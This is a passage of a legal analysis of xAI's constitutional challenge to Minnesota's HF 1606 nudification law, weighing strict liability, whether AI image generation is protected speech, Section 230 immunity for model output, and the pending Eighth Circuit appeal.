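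The legislature could have avoided much of this dispute with an exception for consent. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* argues that Minnesota's own Supreme Court had shown legislators how to write a law that would pass strict scrutiny, and that they ignored that guidance. Consent is hard to verify, since a stalker can tick a box saying the woman in the photo agreed. But the legislature could have let companies use reasonable checks, such as comparing the photo with a live picture of the user.

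### Liability without knowledge

HF 1606 makes a company liable whether or not it knew that a user had created a fake nude. xAI calls this strict liability and says its rules forbid such images, it has blockers in place, and it has sued users who evade them. TechSpot's *xAI loses legal battle against Minnesota nudification law* reports xAI's example of a company that could owe $50 billion if its users made 100,000 nudified images.

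If users tried to nudify a million photos and a company's filters stopped 99.99% of the attempts, the 100 that succeeded would expose the company to penalties of up to $500,000 each, or $50 million in total. A company with no filters that produced 100 fakes would face the same maximum. A judge could set a much lower amount for the careful company, but the law does not require it.

The leading precedent on this point is *Smith v. California* (1959). The Supreme Court overturned a Los Angeles bookseller's conviction under an ordinance that punished selling obscene books even if the seller did not know their contents. The Court reasoned that such a seller would stock only books he had inspected, so the public would lose access to lawful books he had not inspected. An AI company facing $500,000 per mistake might likewise refuse every request involving a beach, a wrestling match or a medical condition.

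The comparison is inexact because an AI company can automatically scan every image before delivering it, while a bookseller cannot read every book. The ordinance was also criminal, while HF 1606 carries only civil penalties. However, the Supreme Court has required some fault in civil defamation cases too.

Minnesota argues that xAI clearly knows about the problem, because the company reports so many illegal images. This shows that the state could probably prove knowledge, but it does not justify a law that requires no such proof. The number of reports is also a poor measure of fault, since a company that searches harder for abuse will report more of it.

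The state could make a better argument from product law, which often makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products even if they were careful. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a family bring product liability claims over a Character.AI chatbot. But someone suing over a product normally has to prove a defect, whereas under HF 1606 a single successful misuse is enough for liability.

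A court could also read the law more narrowly. Under the statute, an owner must not "allow" a user to nudify an image, and a company could argue that it does not allow what it has taken serious steps to prevent. Minnesota's lawyers did not propose that reading, though it might be the easiest way to uphold the law.

In *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* (2026), Jeff Kosseff, a First Amendment expert and law professor at the University of Minnesota, writes that the case arose from a very real harm. He thinks it could matter well beyond nudification, because the Eighth Circuit may settle what state of mind a company must have before a state can hold it liable for AI output. If the court requires knowledge or recklessness, states would have to write laws more like California's.

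### Is making an image speech?

Minnesota argues that strict scrutiny does not apply because its law regulates a product feature, which is conduct. The state relies on rulings about software. A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld a ban on tools that break the digital locks on films and compared selling them to selling lock picks. Another appeals court found that computer code for 3D-printed guns was not expressive. Minnesota also notes that xAI itself calls Grok's image generator a tool and a product.

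xAI replies that a state restricts speech when it restricts the means of producing it. One of its best precedents is also from Minnesota. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special state tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, although paper and ink express nothing by themselves.

xAI has the better of this argument, because HF 1606 depends on what the finished picture shows. A lock pick works the same way whatever film is behind the lock, but a program violates this law only if its output depicts certain parts of a recognizable person's body. A court would probably call that a content-based rule. The state could still try to persuade it to follow the Illinois Supreme Court, which treated a ban on sharing intimate images as content-neutral.

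Minnesota also argues that any free speech rights belong to Grok's users, and that xAI cannot assert those rights because xAI punishes users who make these images. In overbreadth cases, courts relax the rule against asserting other people's rights, but the company must still share an interest with those people. xAI shares an interest with a user who makes an image of a shirtless politician, since it wants to sell that service, but not with one who undresses a classmate in a photo.

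Even under strict scrutiny, the state has a serious case for the law. xAI concedes that preventing fake nudes is an important goal but says existing laws on sharing and removing them are enough. The state's lawyers compare those laws to putting out buckets in a flooding room without fixing the leak. Someone has to find an image before a platform can remove it. Punishing the makers, as Michigan does, would not help the more than half of victims who do not know who made their images.

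The state also cites *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), in which the Supreme Court let copyright owners sue companies that distributed file-sharing software, partly because suing every user was impractical. But the companies were liable because they had promoted their software for illegal copying. *Grokster* is therefore a better precedent for suing a site that advertises undressing women than for a law that applies regardless of the company's purpose.

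### Section 230 and a model's own output

xAI's complaint raises only First Amendment claims, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. HF 1606 states that it does not change the protections of Section 230, so the defense remains available if the state or a victim sues.

That defense may fail under the material contribution test that many courts use. The user provides the photo and the request, but Grok generates the body. Because HF 1606 defines the violation as adding an intimate part that was not in the original, the model makes the unlawful part of the picture. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have also said that it does not cover what generative AI produces.

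xAI could answer that Grok is a neutral tool that carries out users' instructions. Minnesota has made this answer easier by arguing that Grok only helps users create their own content. One of the rulings it cites for this, *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software*, is a Section 230 case that the website won. xAI has the opposite problem. The more it presents Grok's pictures as its own expression, the stronger its free speech claim becomes and the weaker its claim to immunity.

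Section 230 is a much stronger defense for companies that only carry other people's tools. HF 1606 could apply to an app store that lets users download a nudification app, or a social network that runs ads for one. Both would be publishing someone else's information, so Section 230 would probably protect them unless they helped create it.

### While the appeal continues

xAI can avoid the penalties by changing its product. It told the court that it can switch off the image-editing feature selectively, which the state took as evidence that complying would cost little. The company says that its image tool already has "rigorous protections" against sexualized pictures of real people. In July 2026 it began suing users who, it says, evaded them.

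The Eighth Circuit had not ruled on the appeal when Kosseff wrote on November 4. The court could uphold Frank's decision because of the delay alone. That would let the state enforce the law against xAI again but leave open whether the law is constitutional. The state's request to dismiss the case is also on hold. A ruling on the First Amendment would bind federal courts in Minnesota and six other states, among them Missouri, Iowa and Arkansas.

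Minnesota's legislature could change the law without waiting for the court. At the August hearing, Dunn suggested focusing the law on consent and distribution and protecting companies that act in good faith. Limiting the law to distribution would exclude Guistolise's case, but the other two changes would not if the state could show that the company had failed to take reasonable precautions. In August the European Union was also moving to ban nudification apps, and in December 2025, shortly before the Grok episode, the British government had announced plans to do the same.
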